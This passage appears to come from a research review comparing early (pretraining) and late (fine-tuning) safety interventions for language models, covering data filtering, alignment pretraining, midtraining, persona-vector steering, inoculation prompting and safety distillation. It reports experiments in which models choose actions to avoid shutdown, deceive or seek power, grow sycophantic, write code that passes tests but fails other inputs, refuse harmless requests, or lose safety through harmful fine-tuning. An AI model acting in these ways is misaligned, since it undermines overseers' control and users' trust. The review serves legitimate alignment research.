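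Some of the same researchers then tested when to add the safety data, in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, starting with safe text only and adding the safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never. With ordinary sampling, the models that got the safety data after 20% or 60% of training were the safest straight after pretraining. The amount of safety data can't explain this, since models that started on it later got less of it.

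The best time to start depended on how the model was used. Starting at the beginning of pretraining worked best with the search that avoids the warning marker. An earlier start also made safe and harmful text easier to separate with a linear probe on the last layer, and led to fewer refusals of harmless requests. The experiment shows that the beginning isn't always the best time to start, but it doesn't test a correction made after pretraining. Even starting 60% of the way through left 240 billion tokens of training, far more than fine-tuning would use.

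### Leaving knowledge out

Safety fine-tuning tends to leave the old ability in place, so further training can bring it back. This can't happen if the model never learned the ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological threats, which they measured with a public set of proxy questions.

Their filter first checks each document against a list of keywords. In the two-stage version, a small classifier then reads only the documents the list flags. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text, and repeated some of the filtered text so that every model got the same number of tokens.

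The alternative applied after training was circuit breaking, which trains low-rank adapters to push the activations for hazardous text away from their original directions while leaving other activations alone. Before further training, the two approaches did about equally well. Circuit breaking worked better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering worked better when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text soon undid the circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge. The filtered models also resisted relearning for much longer when the new training text was about the missing subject.

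This is good evidence for early correction, because the models had the same architecture, token budget and tests, and the late method was strong. The filtering also did little harm to general performance. With the two-stage filter, the score on a broad knowledge test fell from 45.7% to 44.7%, and scores on three other general tests rose slightly.

When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models still did well on questions about the subject removed from their training data, because they lacked the facts but could still use what was in the passage. Circuit breaking limited this, so it complements filtering. But no combination O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood someone who could both retrain the model and supply the information.

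Filtering made the models in *Safety Pretraining* less safe, but it worked here. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the result depends on what the developer wants to remove. Precise scientific facts appear in few documents, and a model can't reconstruct them without those documents. A tendency such as being insulting or complying with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. They tested this on two models from *Safety Pretraining*. The one trained on filtered text was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, and it was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. Both models were small, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

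### Pretraining on stories about AI

If filtering doesn't work well for tendencies, developers can try adding text instead. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves like the AI systems described in its training text. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights and tested them on 4,174 scenarios. In each scenario, an AI assistant chooses between an aligned action and a misaligned one that would, for example, help it avoid being shut down. For about two thirds of the scenarios, they had also generated thousands of documents describing AI systems in similar situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training text for two of the models.

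| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last row is striking because the effect carried over to scenarios without matching documents. The effect also persisted after both models received the same chat and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

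That second comparison puts late correction at a disadvantage. The safety examples in post-training were mostly about misuse, such as requests for toxic content, while the scenarios were about deception and power-seeking. The ordinary model received no post-training examples targeting those behaviors. As in the earlier studies, the four models were also trained on different total amounts of relevant material.

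Tice and colleagues varied when the aligned documents were added, and the timing made little difference. The finished model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time when the documents were added only in the last 1% of the base model's training, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. The late addition also required a tenth or less of the synthetic text. A developer could therefore apply this correction to an existing base model. The aligned documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, though part of that drop may be chance because each setting was run only once.

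Anthropic trains Claude on documents about its constitution at the same late stage, between pretraining and chat training. Developers call this alignment midtraining, and Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that its effects can be very easy to override. In their fictional setting, a model sends ships on trading runs and can either choose the most profitable ship or follow a charter with seven rules. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which profit and the charter led to the same choice.

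When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92% of the time after the same fine-tuning. Both motives fitted the fine-tuning data equally well, so the difference came from the documents. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with cases in which the assistant chose profit over the charter, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although in chat it endorsed the charter about as much as before.

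This looks like the identification problem again, and a few examples in which the motives conflicted were enough to resolve it. Real fine-tuning data will often contain a few bad examples too.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether the documents could teach rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. They fine-tuned the models on examples of five of the seven rules. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-weight Gemma model. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two rules with general descriptions. The documents also helped less when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on examples. In one model, the documents' advantage fell from 34 percentage points to 8. The researchers acknowledge that companies may have better training recipes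 than the public ones used here.

### Supplying the unwanted trait during fine-tuning

Two other methods act during fine-tuning on data that teach something useful but also a bad habit. Both induce the habit from outside the weights, so that training puts less pressure on the weights to encode it.

Preventative steering uses persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues described in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The vector for a trait such as sycophancy is the difference between a model's average activations when researchers prompt it to show the trait and when they prompt it not to. To correct the trait after training, researchers can subtract the vector from the model's activations whenever it runs. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and leaves it out afterwards.

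Adding a sycophancy vector to a model's activations during fine-tuning can prevent the model from learning to be more sycophantic. Suppose the model can fit its fine-tuning data only if its activations move 3 units along the sycophancy direction. If the developer adds those 3 units during training, training puts almost no pressure on the weights to produce that shift. When the developer stops adding the vector, the model is roughly as sycophantic as it was before fine-tuning.

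Suppose the developer does nothing during training, and the weights learn the shift. The shift will probably carry over only partly to unrelated inputs, so it might be 3 units on questions like the training data and 1 unit on a chemistry question. Subtracting 3 units afterwards corrects the activations on the first kind of question but pushes those on the chemistry question 2 units too far the other way. A model trained with preventative steering has little shift to carry over, and the developer doesn't alter its activations when people use it.

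In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion weights on data that encouraged malice, sycophancy or made-up facts. Steering after training reduced these traits, but strong steering also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Preventative steering, which adds a trait's vector during training, limited the traits with less damage to those scores. Adding the vector at a single layer did not always stop the trait completely, and adding it at several layers worked better.

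Inoculation prompting does the same thing with words. Suppose the training answers are all in Spanish and in capital letters, and the developer wants the model to learn only the capitals. Tan and colleagues (2025) put an instruction to speak Spanish in the training prompts. When tested without that instruction, the model answered in English and in capitals.

As in safety fine-tuning, the gradient for a word shrinks as the model's probability for that word, p, rises. If a Spanish word has a probability of 2%, the factor 1 − p is 0.98, and training strongly increases the model's tendency to write Spanish. If an instruction to write in Spanish has raised the probability to 90%, the factor is only 0.1. Wichers and colleagues, also in 2025, applied the method to code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs, by adding requests for such code to the training prompts. They found that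 the prompts that best elicited the unwanted behaviour before training were also the best at preventing the model from learning it.

Conditional training works similarly, because the model learns to associate bad text with the "bad" marker instead of producing it by default. These methods don't remove the model's ability to produce the unwanted behavior. A model inoculated against writing Spanish can still write it when asked, and a model trained to cheat on request may treat an ambiguous prompt as a request to cheat.

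Intervening after pretraining sometimes works better. Fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues describe inoculation prompting and steering as the best available defences against it. Pretraining on their documents about aligned AI gave no protection.

### The case against early correction

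A developer can prevent only the errors that somebody has foreseen. Every pretraining method above needed the problem defined in advance, through a toxicity classifier, a keyword list or a set of dilemmas. Nobody would have thought to filter for the inherited values that Christian and colleagues found in finished reward models. An early correction can also overshoot, as it apparently did in the reward models that penalise long correct answers.

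Repeating pretraining to correct an error is expensive. Each pretraining run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, or around $40,000 at $2 per hour, for a model far smaller than the leading ones. A failed correction after training may take only an afternoon. Adding documents at the end of pretraining avoids most of the expense of a full run, but it can't erase what the model learned from earlier documents.

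Filters also discard useful text. In the last stage of pretraining, the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged 9.4% of the documents, but the filter removed only 5.0% after a classifier checked the flagged ones. The list alone would have removed nearly twice as much. Even a perfect filter would remove knowledge that doctors and vaccine researchers need. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could give trusted users a database of the removed knowledge. However, anyone who can search that database directly may not need the model.

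Most of these comparisons used small models. The models in the pretraining experiments had between 124 million and 6.9 billion weights, and those in *Alignment Pretraining* were too weak to be tested on tasks that require acting over many steps. The study with the largest model, by Baines and colleagues, gives the least support to early correction, but it tested documents added after pretraining and used a different kind of task.

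### Passing early safety on to another model

This case would be much weaker if one developer could do the expensive pretraining once and others could copy the benefit. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's predictions. The teacher was the 1.7-billion-weight model from *Safety Pretraining*, and the main student was SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model with the same architecture.

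In the method that worked, the student writes its own continuation of a prompt taken from the safety-pretraining data. At each position, the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token, and training reduces the divergence

Σ p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v))

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v, q(v) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the student's most likely tokens. If the student gives a harmful continuation 30% and a safe one 70%, while the teacher gives them 1% and 99%, the divergence is 0.78, and nearly all the pressure is on the harmful token. The student therefore gets corrected on the mistakes it actually makes. A second loss term, on ordinary chat and safety examples, preserves its other abilities.

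The table shows how often each model answered harmful requests before and after fine-tuning on school maths. Ability is the average score on four general tests.

| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained model, with safety fine-tuning | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Student with ordinary safety fine-tuning | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| Student distilled from a teacher with only safety fine-tuning | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
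| Student distilled on the safety-pretrained teacher's answers | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Student distilled on its own answers | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

Maths fine-tuning raised the rate by 11.6 points after ordinary safety fine-tuning, by 5.0 points after the successful distillation, and by 0.6 points in the safety-pretrained model itself. The late correction thus provided about 60% of the safety-pretrained model's extra robustness over ordinary safety fine-tuning. The two failed versions suggest that the student needs both a safety-pretrained teacher and correction on its own answers.

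Shang and colleagues suggest that safety pretraining may have lowered the teacher's ability scores, though the evidence for this is weak. The teacher scored 26.6% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, but the comparison model in *Safety Pretraining*, trained on unfiltered text, scored only 27.4%. SmolLM2 had the advantage of training on far more text.

The benefit was smaller in models less like the teacher. Llama models split text into different tokens, so the researchers first had to align the two sets of tokens. By the same calculation, distillation supplied about 47% of the extra robustness in a 3-billion-weight Llama and 31% in an 8-billion-weight one. The benefit did carry over to a model that also takes images as input, which answered 9% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on science questions, compared with 33% for a version with ordinary safety fine-tuning. A filtered model from *Deep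 Ignorance* could also serve as a teacher. Its student stayed ignorant of the filtered material through maths fine-tuning better than a model treated with a standard unlearning method, but the student lost more general ability.

The distilled student was less resistant to harmful fine-tuning data than the safety-pretrained model. The researchers replaced part of the maths data with harmful questions and answers, then tested the models on a separate set of harmful questions. With no harmful training data, the distilled student gave harmful answers 21% of the time, compared with 38% for the student with ordinary safety fine-tuning. With 10% harmful data, the figures were 51% and 57%, and from 20% upwards there was no clear difference between the two students. At 20%, the safety-pretrained model gave harmful answers only 23% of the time.
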